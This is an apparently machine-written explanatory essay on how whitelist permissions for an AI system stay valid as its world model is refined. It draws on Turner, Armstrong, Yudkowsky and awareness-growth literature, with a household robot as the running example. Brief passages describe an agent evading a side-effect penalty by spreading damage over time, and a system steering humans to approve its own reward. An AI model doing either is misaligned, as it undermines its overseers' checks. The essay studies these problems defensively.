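# Defining permitted categories that stay valid as an AI's world model changes

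## Whitelist entries, world models and what it means for an entry to stay valid

A whitelist specifies the only things a system may do. Computer security has long used whitelists, for instance to control which programs may run on a machine. They are appealing for AI safety because nobody can list every harmful thing a capable machine might do, while a list of harmless things can start short and grow. An incomplete blacklist allows harm, whereas an incomplete whitelist normally only makes the system less useful by ruling out some safe actions.

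Each line of the whitelist is an entry, which permits whatever falls under some category. Suppose a household robot has the entry "discard packaging". The entry's author, the householder, was thinking of the cartons, film and foam that come with deliveries. The permitted category is "packaging", and its extension is the set of actual things it covers, such as the carton now in the hall and the packaging from future deliveries. The householder has never seen most of these things, so she wrote down a category instead of listing them.

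The interpreter is whoever or whatever decides whether the thing in front of the robot's camera falls under the entry. It might be a rule that a programmer wrote, a classifier trained on labelled photographs, or a language model that reads the entry alongside a description of the scene.

The interpreter has access only to the robot's world model, not to the carton itself. The world model is the internal representation of its surroundings that the robot uses to predict what its actions will do. A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it distinguishes. If the model stores only a class, a position and a size for each object, an interpreter built on it can't tell an empty box from a full one, because fullness is not in the ontology. In real systems, the ontology is often less clear. Koen Holtman, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), points out that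 designers typically invent their own data types for a model's states, to fit as much relevant detail as possible into limited storage, and that the learned model may end up almost a black box. In a large neural network, there may be no component that an engineer could identify as the ontology.

Let x be an actual thing, m(x) the world model's representation of it, and I the interpreter. The robot may discard x when I(m(x)) is "yes".

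### What can change

The wording of an entry can change, as when the householder edits "packaging" to "packaging and junk mail". She knows she made the change, and she can compare the old text with the new.

The interpreter can change while the entry's wording stays the same. For example, the manufacturer might ship a new classifier, or lower the old one's confidence threshold for a "yes" from 0.9 to 0.8. The householder may not be told, but anyone who has both versions can compare them by running them on the same pictures.

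The world model can also change while both stay the same. Suppose the interpreter is a single line of code that checks whether an object's label is "packaging". The manufacturer then trains the robot's perception further on pictures from warehouses and supermarkets, where the trade counts jars and bottles as packaging whether they are full or empty. The wording of the entry and the line of code have not changed, but a full jar of jam now carries the label "packaging", and the robot may throw it out. In the notation, m has changed and I has not, yet the verdict I(m(x)) on the same jar has gone from "no" to "yes".

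A change of world model is the hardest of these changes to notice, because it involves no edit to anything that looks like the whitelist. It is also likely to be the most common in a system that keeps learning.

### Validity and the two errors

An entry stays valid if it keeps admitting only what its author would permit, and still admits enough to be useful. It can go wrong through a false admission, where the interpreter allows something the author would have refused, like the jam. The opposite error is a false exclusion, where the interpreter refuses something the author would have allowed, like a plain carton that the robot leaves in the hall.

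The standard here is the author's judgment, which can differ from the dictionary definition. A watchmaker's presentation case is packaging by any ordinary definition, but if the householder wants to keep it, throwing it out is a false admission, however well the interpreter understood the word. This definition of validity also assumes that her judgment stays fixed. If she changes her mind about what counts as rubbish, the entry needs rewriting even if nothing in the robot has changed.

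Validity should include usefulness because an interpreter that refuses everything never makes a false admission, but an entry under which the robot discards nothing is not doing its job. False exclusions are easier to notice and correct than false admissions. If cartons pile up in the hall, the householder gets annoyed and complains. If a shoebox of letters goes out with the recycling, she may not miss it for a year, and by then nobody can get it back. This difference is a good reason to prefer false exclusions, up to a point. It also means that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the entry is working.

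A good record so far also does not guarantee that an entry will stay valid. According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, most descriptive labels stand for collections of correlated features, not fundamental concepts. For example, the "packaging" left in the hall after a delivery was wrapped round a product, and it is light, empty and unwanted. An interpreter that relies on any one of these features will agree with the householder for months, until an object turns up that has some of them but not others. Holtman makes a similar point about the world model itself. A lookup table that stores the outcome of every recorded situation will match the record perfectly, but it will fail on any combination of situation and action that the record lacks. He concludes that a learning system has to rely on more than its observations, usually some preference for compact explanations. Agreement with the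 householder over last year's deliveries is evidence about next year's, but that evidence gets weaker the more the deliveries or the robot change.

### Turner's whitelist of class changes

Alex Turner's *Worrying about the Vase* (June 2018, written as TurnTrout) proposed a whitelist for learning agents that makes most of these parts explicit. To limit side effects, it allows a few effects and penalises all others. Without such a penalty, an agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase.

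The agent begins by dividing what it knows of the world into objects. For each object it holds a probability distribution over possible classes, so that something on the hall floor might be packaging with probability 0.7 and a storage box with probability 0.3. When the agent acts, these beliefs shift, and Turner measures the effect of the action by how much probability moves from one class to another. The whitelist is a set of permitted moves between classes, which the agent picks up from examples of acceptable changes, such as videos of other agents making them. Movement along a permitted route costs nothing, and any other movement brings a penalty in proportion to the probability that moved. The designer subtracts the penalty from the ordinary reward R, so that for a state s, an action a and a next state s′ the agent receives

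R(s, a, s′) − Penalty(s, s′).

In this scheme, "discard packaging" becomes a permitted change from packaging to waste. Suppose the robot throws out the doubtful object on the floor and is then certain that it is waste. A probability of 0.7 has moved from packaging to waste, which is permitted, and 0.3 has moved from storage box to waste, which is not on the list and is therefore penalised. Usefully, this makes the robot more reluctant to discard an object when it is less sure that the object is packaging. But the safeguard depends on the classifier having doubts. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that a box of letters is packaging, the penalty almost vanishes.

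Permitted changes run in one direction, so an agent allowed to turn packaging into waste may not be allowed to turn waste back into packaging. They also chain together, so an agent that may go from a to b and from b to c can get from a to c if it can carry out both steps. Because the method penalises other changes rather than forbidding them, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Turner counted this in his method's favour when a commenter compared it with a rival from Satinder Singh's laboratory. The rival method listed the features of the world that an agent might alter, guaranteed that the agent would respect the list, and let it ask a human about changing a few more. Turner objected that such features are hard to define outside toy problems. If an interior door may be open, what about a door that is unlocked but closed, or slightly ajar? This is a fair question, but it applies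 to object classes too. Turner's method relies on a classifier to separate those classes, and a householder who uses it still needs to know how the classifier separates them.

Turner tested the idea on 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five squares by five. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no penalty for breaking objects. One agent was a plain Q-learner, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to, and the other was the same learner with a whitelist. Turner simulated imperfect perception by drawing the classifier's confidence in each object's true class from a distribution centred on 0.8, with varying spread. At reasonable levels of noise, the agent with the whitelist finished every level without side effects, while the plain learner broke over 80 vases. As the noise increased, the whitelisted agent began to fail some levels,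 though never more than about ten. Its errors were mostly in doing too little, which is less harmful than doing too much.

This is an old result in a very small world, and it shows that the mechanism does what it should when someone supplies the right classes and leaves them alone. Turner listed what he was taking for granted, and said that he was not claiming it was true:

- The agent's world model breaks down into discrete objects, with no need to recognise a forest, a tree in it and the tree's bark all at once.
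- The ontology describes, directly or indirectly, the vast majority of bad side effects.
- That ontology "remains in place".

Some researchers still build models that meet the first assumption. *Object-Oriented Transition Modeling* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns logical decision trees describing how the objects in an environment change from one step to the next. The second assumption fails in some cases even by Turner's own account. His agent would receive no penalty for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because the drive would still be a drive afterwards. In the discussion below the post, Abram Demski said he thought the approach was useful for housecleaning robots but likely to stop being useful somewhere between those and superintelligence.

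The third assumption matters most for a whitelist that has to last. The penalty compares the agent's beliefs before and after an action, class by class, which makes sense only if the classes stay the same. If the agent reorganises its classes in between, the amount of probability that moved from packaging to waste is undefined until someone specifies which new classes correspond to the old ones. TurnTrout recognised this problem and illustrated it with a tile floor that the agent comes to see as many separate tiles. He thought it would be tricky to prove that a whitelist survives such a change, even for someone who knew the correct mapping. In the comments, he said he had relaxed the problem by assuming "a friendly ontology".

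His later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner et al.), measures side effects differently, by penalising shifts in an agent's ability to achieve randomly generated goals. This penalty needs no list of permitted class changes, so a householder has no place to enter a category such as "packaging". Anyone who wants to use a whitelist still has to work out how to keep its entries valid.

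### A changed model and an unfamiliar input

A change in the world model is different from a more familiar problem in machine learning, where the model stays the same but receives an input unlike anything in its training, though the two are easily confused. Holtman separated them in a reply to a post by Stuart Armstrong, who had treated them together. *Technical model refinement formalism* sets out Armstrong's framework, which describes a model by a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q.

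Holtman's example is a classifier that sorts small colour pictures into cats and dogs. Its F consists of a symbol for every possible picture, plus the symbols "cat" and "dog", and its Q gives the probability of "cat" for any picture. The training set contains only black cats and white dogs, so the classifier learns to sort by colour and answers "dog" when shown a white cat. The picture is new to the classifier, but the model has not changed, because F already had a symbol for the picture and Q is the same as when training ended. Holtman distinguishes this kind of unfamiliar input from a change of model, which the learning system makes to itself.

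Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, if lessons from one case might carry over to the other. Holtman replied that the two problems need different kinds of prevention. A designer can guard against unfamiliar input by improving the system's surroundings or giving it a way to detect that it has left its training distribution, but has to alter the learning system itself to prevent harmful changes to its model. He agreed that the remedies may be similar once something has gone wrong, such as switching the machine off.

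Holtman also points out that in most deep neural networks F never changes, because all learning takes place in the numbers that represent Q, and that any system can be described this way mathematically. On a strict reading, hardly any present-day network ever changes its ontology. For a whitelist, it seems better to compare verdicts. If the robot is shown the same carton before and after an update and its answer to "is this packaging?" differs, the model or the interpreter has changed in a way that matters to the entry, whether or not F has changed. If the robot is the same as yesterday but encounters a kind of foil pouch it has never seen, the problem is unfamiliar input.

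The two problems need different checks. An engineer can keep a file of old cases and rerun them after every update, which would catch the jar of jam if the file included one. The file would not help with the foil pouch. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch the pouch, but it is unlikely to flag the jam, which the robot has seen every morning for years.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that most such detectors are better at detecting a foreign object when it resembles what the classifier attends to. When the classifier looked for red skin lesions, they detected red ink and red colour charts significantly better than green or black ones. If household robots behave the same way, one that has learned to look for brown cardboard would be more likely to query an odd brown object than an odd green one.

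Updating the model may also disturb the detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examines this link by running 21 detection methods on 56 trained versions of one image-recognition architecture. A manufacturer who retrains the robot would therefore do well to retest the detector as well as the file of old cases.

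## When a finer model splits a permitted category

Rerunning a file of old cases will reveal any verdict that an update has changed. But an update can cause trouble without changing any old verdict if it lets the robot distinguish things it used to treat as the same. Suppose the robot had a single class for packaging, and now distinguishes cardboard, plastic film and cans that held paint thinner. The householder's entry is still "discard packaging", so someone has to decide which of the three she permitted.

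### Armstrong's formalism

In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong represents a model as a triple M = (F, E, Q) of features, environments and probabilities. Each feature has a name and a range of possible values, such as "temperature" with any positive number. An environment is one way of filling in the features, and E is the set of environments the model allows. Q is a probability distribution over E that encodes the model's predictions. For a gas, F might contain pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and Q would express the ideal gas law, which gives any one of these from the other three.

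A finer model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) could include the space that the molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas. M treated a litre of gas at room temperature and pressure as one environment, but M* splits it into several, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. The projection q maps each of these back to the original environment, in this case by dropping the size of the molecules. Every environment in E must have at least one in E* that projects to it, so that M* can describe everything M could. M* may also allow for situations that M could not describe, and q does not apply to those.

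M* counts as a refinement only if its predictions, translated back into the terms of M, are at least as good as M's. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan 2022), Armstrong explains that if the translated probabilities exactly match M's, the change is a pure refinement, which adds detail and corrects nothing. More often the two differ a little, because M* also corrects some of M's mistakes.

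Now take a rule R that applies to the old environments. In Armstrong's work R is usually a reward function, but it could equally be a whitelist entry that returns 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "not permitted". A refactoring of R is a rule R* for the new model that agrees with R wherever q applies:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)).

This determines R* on every environment that projects to an old one, but not on any others. Countless rules therefore qualify, most of them absurd. Armstrong narrows them to natural refactorings, roughly those that are simple to state in the new model's features. The refinement splinters R when several natural refactorings give clearly different results. He leaves the user to define "simple" and "clearly different", so splintering is a matter of degree.

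### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong's main example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that do. A supervisor counts the rubes by counting red objects. A machine with better sensors registers colour, texture, shape and glow, and has to take over the supervisor's rule.

"Count the red objects" is one refactoring of that rule. "Count the cubes" is another, and so is any weighted sum of red, smooth, cube and dark in which the weights add up to 1. One of the rules that Armstrong considers is

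cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red,

which has colour the wrong way round. It still gives every rube 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 and every blegg 0, so it matches the supervisor perfectly. The choice between these rules makes no difference until the factory receives something that is neither a rube nor a blegg. A smooth, dark, blue cube scores 0 if the machine counts red objects, 1 if it counts cubes, and 2 under the formula above. Armstrong also offers a red, dark, furry egg filled with vanadium, a metal otherwise found in bleggs. It resembles a rube in two respects and a blegg in three.

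A category can split without any such disagreement. If the machine learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, and every rube is one or the other, it now has two kinds of rube, but the natural refactorings still agree about all of them. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a case where the agreement later ends. An AI system gets reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction", and it later starts to register whether they smile. At first the clicks and smiles coincide almost perfectly, so it hardly matters whether the reward is about clicks or smiles. The reward splinters only later, when some smiling people leave without clicking and some bored people click at random.

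Without the restriction to natural rules, the first new object would split every category. The rule "count the red objects except the new one" fits all the old cases, even if the new object is an ordinary rube.

### How small steps can hide a question

The order in which a model changes can determine how a rule is applied. Suppose that every object in training was a red cube or a blue egg, but colour and shape vary independently in the wider world. A machine that registers only colour has learned to count red objects. When it moves into the wider world, it has only one natural way to extend the rule, which is by colour. If it later gets a shape sensor, the rule already determines whether each red egg or blue cube counts, so the only natural choice is to keep counting red objects.

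If the machine makes the same change in one jump, it has to work out which rule the training cases support, given both colour and shape. "Red" and "cube" fit those cases equally well, so the rule splinters into two. The small steps settled that choice through verdicts on red eggs that no human had given.

The household robot could do the same thing without anyone noticing. The householder approves throwing out some cartons in the hall, all of them cardboard and empty. The robot's camera registers material but not contents, so the robot applies the rule "cardboard" in the other rooms. A later update lets it weigh boxes and so tell full ones from empty ones, but the rule still covers both, and the robot throws out the boxes of old letters in the study. If it had rechecked the cartons she approved, it would have found that they were both cardboard and empty, but not which of these mattered to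 her.

Armstrong therefore recommends checking for splintering directly against the training environment rather than against earlier refactorings. For a whitelist, this means keeping the original approved cases and checking each new model against them, not against the previous version of the entry.

The formalism makes the problem easier to state but does not predict how often a real split will be harmless. Armstrong told Filan that the formalism may be too general, since one can easily build toy examples in which a concept extends well and others in which it cannot. He thought the difficulty of extending human values was more a matter for experiment than for theory.

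### The same extension, used differently

A pure refinement does have one reassuring property. Let P be the set of old descriptions that count as packaging, and let q⁻¹(P) be the set of all new descriptions that project into P. Write m(x) and m*(x) for the old and new models' descriptions of an actual thing x. If the change is a pure refinement, forgetting the new detail gives back the old description, so q(m*(x)) = m(x) for everything the old model could describe. It follows that

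m*(x) is in q⁻¹(P) exactly when q(m*(x)) is in P, and therefore exactly when m(x) is in P.

The entry q⁻¹(P) covers just what P covered. Engineers who know q don't even have to write a new interpreter, because they can project each new description and hand the result to the old one. (Finding q when nobody has written it down is a problem of translation between models.)

Armstrong's conditions on the probabilities lead to a similar result. When a set of environments is carried from one model to the other, in either direction, its probability must not fall. For a pure refinement this gives

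Q(P) ≤ Q*(q⁻¹(P)) ≤ Q(P),

so the two must be equal, and the new model predicts that packaging will turn up exactly as often as before.

Few updates only refine the model. Armstrong describes most model changes as refinements followed by improvements. If the update also corrects an error, so that the new model classifies as a storage box something the old model took for packaging, then q(m*(x)) no longer equals m(x) and the argument fails for that object. The householder will probably welcome the correction, but it changes which objects the permitted category covers, and someone should check that change.

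Even where the argument holds, the entry q⁻¹(P) can become unsafe, because the householder approved the category without knowing about its subtypes and the robot can now choose among them. This can happen even though the entry meets a criterion of the kind TurnTrout was at first fairly optimistic about, that an agent should give the same worlds the same scores before and after its ontology changes.

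Suppose a garage holds 500 items of packaging, and ten of them (2 per cent) are hazardous to put in the bin because they are cans that held paint thinner. The robot has time to discard only ten items. If it can't tell which are hazardous and picks at random, on average 2 per cent of what it discards will be hazardous, and about four times in five it will pick no hazardous items. After the refinement, it can tell the cans from the cartons, and it may find that cans are quicker to discard because they don't need flattening. A robot that is trying to finish quickly will then pick all ten cans. The hazardous share of its discards rises from an average of 2 per cent to 100 per cent, although the entry still covers the same 500 items.

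The average harm from a discard is the sum of pᵢhᵢ over the subtypes, where hᵢ is the harm from discarding one item of subtype i and pᵢ is that subtype's share of discards. The refinement doesn't change any hᵢ, but it lets the robot control the shares, which used to depend on which items were present.

The entry was arguably faulty before the update, since it already wrongly admitted hazardous cans. But a householder might reasonably accept a 2 per cent error rate in exchange for a clear garage, and she never agreed to 100 per cent. The finer model also lets her exclude cans, which was pointless while the robot couldn't recognise them, and it lets a robot with any reason to avoid hazards leave them alone without being told. The danger arises when the robot prefers the subtype she would object to and nobody has told her that the subtype exists.

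An engineer could preserve the old error rate by making the robot ignore the new distinction and pick packaging at random. That might do as a stopgap, but it would be hard to defend for long, because the robot would still be binning hazardous cans that it could recognise.

The garage holds only ten cans, which limits the effect of the robot's preference unless the robot can make more of what it prefers, for instance by pouring away thinner to get an empty can. *Reward splintering for AI design* discusses a larger version of this problem, in which an AI system learns to enforce the law while the law is fixed, then becomes powerful enough that the content of the law depends on its own choices. The post treats this as a further form of splintering that might call for extra caution.

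### Subtypes and parts

A refinement can also divide what the old model described as one object into parts. In TurnTrout's tile floor example, the agent at first incurs a penalty for breaking up the floor. Once it represents the floor as many tiles, it can remove them without a penalty, because no single tile is a floor and no tile has broken.

The same-extension argument doesn't cover this case. A cardboard carton projects to packaging, but a single tile doesn't project to anything, because the old model had no description of one tile. The projection still works for the whole room, mapping an arrangement of tiles to "a room with a floor" or "a room with a broken floor", but it doesn't classify the tile in the robot's gripper.

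When a finer model divides objects into parts, the permission "discard packaging" can extend to things it never covered. Suppose the old model represents a vinyl record in its sleeve as one object, a record, which the robot may not discard. A finer model represents the disc and the cardboard sleeve as separate objects. The sleeve is packaging by any ordinary definition, so the robot throws it out, though the householder never approved anything like this. The error occurs because the new model separates the sleeve from an object outside her category and places it inside the category, not because it divides the category into subtypes.

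A sensible precaution is for the robot to project the whole room into the old model's terms, as it was before the action and as it would be afterwards, and judge the action by the difference. Here, a record has turned into a damaged record, which the list doesn't permit. The check works less well when damage builds up gradually. Removing one tile of forty may leave a room that still projects to "a room with a floor", and so may removing the next. TurnTrout's method has a related weakness, because it discounts small shifts in belief as probable sensor noise, so an agent could avoid the penalty by spreading a side effect over a long time. The robot would catch more gradual damage if it also compared the room with its state at the start of the week.

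### Which subtypes should inherit the permission

When a category splits into subtypes, the designer can let all of them inherit the permission, let none inherit it, limit it to subtypes found among the approved examples, or have the robot ask. Suppose the householder has approved 200 items and refused none. The new model classifies 180 of them as cardboard and 20 as film. None are cans, because she approved things from the hall and the cans pile up in the garage.

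| Policy | Cardboard (180) | Film (20) | Cans (0) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inherit | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permits cans with no evidence that she would |
| None inherit | Refused | Refused | Refused | Wastes all 200 approvals |
| Only subtypes among the examples | Permitted | Permitted | Refused | Assumes she could see the difference when she approved |
| Ask | Her decision | Her decision | Her decision | Takes up her time |

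The first policy, q⁻¹(P), lets every subtype of a permitted category inherit the permission. It keeps the robot useful and requires no input from the householder, and it is reasonable when the new distinction clearly has no bearing on why she gave the permission. Armstrong gave Filan the example of a car in a new colour, which is still a car. But some concepts have more than one successor. He suggested that the old idea of temperature has led both to the quantity that physicists define and to the study of how warm people feel. The first policy treats every new distinction as if it mattered as little as the car's colour.

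If no subtype inherits the permission, the robot stops discarding anything until the householder gives permission again. That would be tolerable after one large update, but not if the robot learns a new distinction every week. She would probably get tired of being asked and approve everything without looking.

The third policy uses the evidence better, but there is more evidence for some materials than for others. She approved all 180 cardboard items, so if they are a fair sample of cardboard, we can be 95 per cent confident that she would object to no more than about 2 per cent of it. For film, with only 20 approvals, the limit is about 14 per cent. She has approved no cans, so the evidence sets no limit for them. Pooling the 200 approvals gives a limit of 1.5 per cent, but this applies only as long as the robot discards the same mix of things that she approved.

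To apply this policy, the robot has to sort the householder's old approvals by a distinction its model didn't make when she gave them. A log with 200 lines reading "packaging, approved" is useless for this, so the manufacturer needs the original pictures or something equally detailed. The householder must also have been able to recognise the subtype herself. If she had been approving photographs from the garage, about four of the 200 items would have been cans, and on a small screen she might have mistaken them for soup tins. The policy would then permit hazardous cans based on approvals she gave without knowing what the items were. Her old approvals can still be informative if only the robot missed the distinction, but if she missed it too, they are weak evidence of what she would have decided, and somebody needs to ask her.

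Asking about every subtype isn't feasible either. Ten new yes-or-no features can divide packaging into 1,024 subtypes, and people wouldn't tolerate a robot that asked about each one. If the robot relied on examples alone, 200 approvals would cover at most 200 subtypes, and it would refuse the rest, which is more than four fifths of the total. Most of these distinctions won't matter, but it is hard to find the few that do.

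Armstrong told Filan about one approach, using the example of pictures that show two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the labelled pictures, the digits are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any curve of either digit could also be used to sort the pictures. Which features are worth separating depends on the unlabelled pictures that come later. If many of them show a zero above a one, the system should separate the upper digit from the lower. If instead the left and right halves of digits no longer match, it should separate those. By analogy, the robot needs to raise a distinction only when the things it encounters show that the distinction could change its verdict.

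*Reward splintering for AI design* gives a way to measure this. The system collects several rules that fit the labelled cases, gives more weight to those that fit better and are simpler, and works out the highest score it could achieve by following each rule alone. It then compares the weighted average of these scores with the best score it could achieve on the weighted mixture of the rules. Suppose two equally weighted rules, "discard cardboard" and "discard what is empty", each award one point per suitable item, and the robot has time to discard ten items. In a garage full of empty cartons, it can score ten on both rules at once, so the gap is zero and it has no need to ask. In a garage that holds only full cartons and empty jars, it could score ten by following either rule alone but at most five on the mixture, and this gap of five is a reason to stop and ask.

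The robot's choice of question also matters. If it asks "Shall I clear the old tins out of the garage?", she is likely to say yes without knowing what she is deciding. Asking "May I put cans that held paint thinner in the household bin?" makes the decision clear. The same post warns that a system able to predict the answers to its questions is close to choosing its own reward and getting humans to approve it. TurnTrout also suggested letting an agent propose additions to its whitelist, but wanted the agent to be indifferent to whether they were approved, so that it would have no reason to manipulate anyone.

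Armstrong generally advises being conservative when models splinter. For the 200 approvals, it is probably best to let cardboard and film inherit the permission, withhold it from cans, and ask about cans if they start to get in the way. Withholding permission in the meantime treats the entry as a conservative concept, a category that admits as little as possible beyond the approved examples. The manufacturer should also track what the robot discards. Film made up a tenth of the approvals, and if it grows to half of the discards, the robot is no longer doing quite what the householder approved, even though every item belongs to a permitted subtype.

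### Particle size in European food law

Food regulators have faced a similar problem, because an additive can keep its name while the substance changes. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008) allows only additives on the official lists to be sold and used in food. Under Article 12, a listed additive counts as a different additive if its production method or starting materials change significantly, or if its particle size changes, "for example through nanotechnology". Producers may not sell the changed version until the list has a new entry or the official specifications have changed. The preamble adds that the European Food Safety Authority should evaluate an additive when its production method differs significantly from the one covered by the original risk assessment.

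This is narrower than a rule that no subtype inherits the permission. The law specifies in advance which kinds of difference end the permission, and other differences leave it in place. A householder could likewise write that her permission does not extend to packaging that differs in what it used to hold. This would spare her many questions, but the robot would still have to recognise which of its learned distinctions were about former contents.

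Article 12 applies when the substance itself changes, whereas a refinement changes only what the robot can distinguish among things that were already there. The European Union has a less strict procedure for new knowledge about an unchanged additive. Article 26 requires producers and users to report immediately any new information that might affect the safety assessment, and the additive stays on the list unless the authorities amend the list. This procedure is reasonable for the cans while the robot discards them at the old rate. Once the robot starts to single them out, Article 12's stricter rule fits better, because the householder has never approved a bin full of cans.

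## When the model gains a concept the list never mentioned

When the householder approves 200 items, she gives the robot evidence about every property on which those items differ. Some were large and some small, so size probably doesn't matter to her. She gives it no evidence about properties they all shared, such as not being radioactive or not having a sleeping cat inside. If the items she refused also had no radiation or cats, a rule that mentions either will fit her decisions no better than a rule that doesn't, and a learner that prefers simple rules will leave both out. Armstrong's example is an AI system that learns to distinguish happy humans from sad ones. Everyone in the training examples is human, so the learned rule may not require a human, and the system could end up replacing people with humanoid robots.

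*Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the former reference website Arbital, sets out Yudkowsky's version, the burrito problem. An AI system sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other things contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups won't exclude it. The designers can add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system may still make one with ricin. If they add a ricin example too, it may make one with iodine-131, a radioactive isotope. Each negative example deals with one hazard, so a whitelist entry that depends on negative examples for its safety has the weakness of a blacklist.

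The robot may already represent the missing property but ignore it. For example, it might have a gas sensor whose readings have never affected a decision. Or its model may have no concept of the property, in which case no method of learning can add the property to the entry until an update supplies the concept.

### What a new possibility does to old probabilities

Philosophers and economists call it "awareness growth" when an agent first conceives of a possibility. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate its two kinds with a trip to the cinema. A filmgoer knows that tonight's film is French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If she realises that the dialogue may be easy or difficult, each of her four possibilities divides in two, which is a refinement. If she realises that the film could be a drama, she adds two possibilities that none of the old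 ones contained, which is an expansion.

Refinement here is close to Armstrong's, but an expansion adds cases that no projection can map back to the old model. For example, the robot might assume that every box by the front door is either packaging or a storage box, and then think of a third possibility, a parcel waiting to go back to the shop.

Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this. It rules out possibilities as evidence comes in, and it can't give a positive probability to something that had none. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the opposite process, in which the set of possibilities grows. One of their historical examples is syphilis, a consequence of sex that Europeans could not have taken into account before they reached the New World. Under their rule, the new possibilities draw probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios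 between the old ones stay the same. If A and B are old events that exclude each other, P is the probability before the change and P⁺ the probability after it, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the robot gives the box by the door a probability of 0.8 of being packaging and 0.2 of being a storage box, and it discards anything with a probability above 0.7 of being packaging. It then gains the concept of a return parcel and gives the box a probability of 0.2 of being one. The remaining 0.8 is split four to one as before, so packaging falls to 0.64 and storage to 0.16. The robot now leaves the box alone, although it has learned nothing new about the box. Any probability above one in eight for return parcels would have the same effect, and the rule doesn't determine what that probability should be.

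Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios sometimes ought to change. Their filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and associates easy dialogue with thrillers. Once she realises that dialogue varies in difficulty, she has reason to raise the probability of a thriller relative to a comedy. She already had the information about the owner, but she couldn't use it until she had the concept of difficulty in dialogue.

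The same could happen to the robot, with larger consequences. Suppose the householder's calendar has shown a van booking for a week, and an update gives the robot the concept of moving house. The robot now thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that she is moving. If she is, the chance that the box is packaging is 20 per cent, and if she isn't, it is 80 per cent. The overall probability that the box is packaging becomes 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, down from 0.8. Defenders of the rule could say that the robot first becomes aware of moving house, with the ratios intact, and then, separately, learns something. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since no new evidence prompts it. The dispute hardly matters for a whitelist, because the robot ends up at 0.35 either way.

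Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two cases that are harder to explain away. In the first, a guest in a shared flat hears singing from the shower. She thinks it is either the landlord or his tenant Bob, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then she realises there might be another tenant. The rule keeps "landlord" and "tenant" equally likely, and since one of them must be singing, both stay at 0.5. It also keeps "landlord" and "Bob" equally likely, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of 0. A more sensible response is to lower the landlord and Bob equally, say to 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises to 0.6.

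In Mahtani's second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker then becomes aware that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of "tails" should stay at 0.5, and only the probability of "lion" should fall. The old probabilities are the same as in the shower case, but the correct new ones differ, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can be right in both cases.

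A robot could face either case. Suppose something lies under a dust sheet, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to stored belongings and 0.5 to packaging. Cartons are the only packaging it knows. It then conceives of foam blocks and assigns them 0.2.

| Possibility | Before | After, if every kind of object is a separate candidate | After, if the householder has said that half of what is under dust sheets is hers to keep |
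|---|---|---|---|
| Belongings | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Carton | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Foam block | Not conceived | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Packaging in total | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The rise to 0.6 is more worrying for a whitelist, since the robot becomes more likely to discard the object merely because packaging turns out to come in another form. With the box by the door, the robot at least erred towards false exclusion.

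Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, a first-time visitor would be mildly surprised to meet a second tenant, while an old friend of the landlord would be astonished. A robot will have a comparable disposition only if its training or programmers supplied one. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that theorists need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before they need a rule for extending probabilities to it. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, writes that epistemologists don't yet have a satisfactory account of such changes.

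Engineers can still reserve some probability for "something else". Steele and Stefánsson prefer to do without such a catch-all, but they list several philosophers who use one. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that its catch-alls are defective. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine and have beliefs about how likely that is. Suppose the robot had given packaging 0.72, storage 0.18 and "something else" 0.1. If return parcels should get 0.06, all of it can come from the reserve, and packaging stays at 0.72. If they should get 0.2, the reserve is too small, and packaging has to fall to 0.64 as before.

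### Conservative concepts

Another reply is to define the permitted category so narrowly that it excludes most of what nobody thought of. Such a category is a conservative concept, which Arbital illustrates with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which are not much like the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too and includes nine numbers. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and includes seven, because it leaves out 9 and 15. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it isn't simple, and as a permission it would be useless for anything new.

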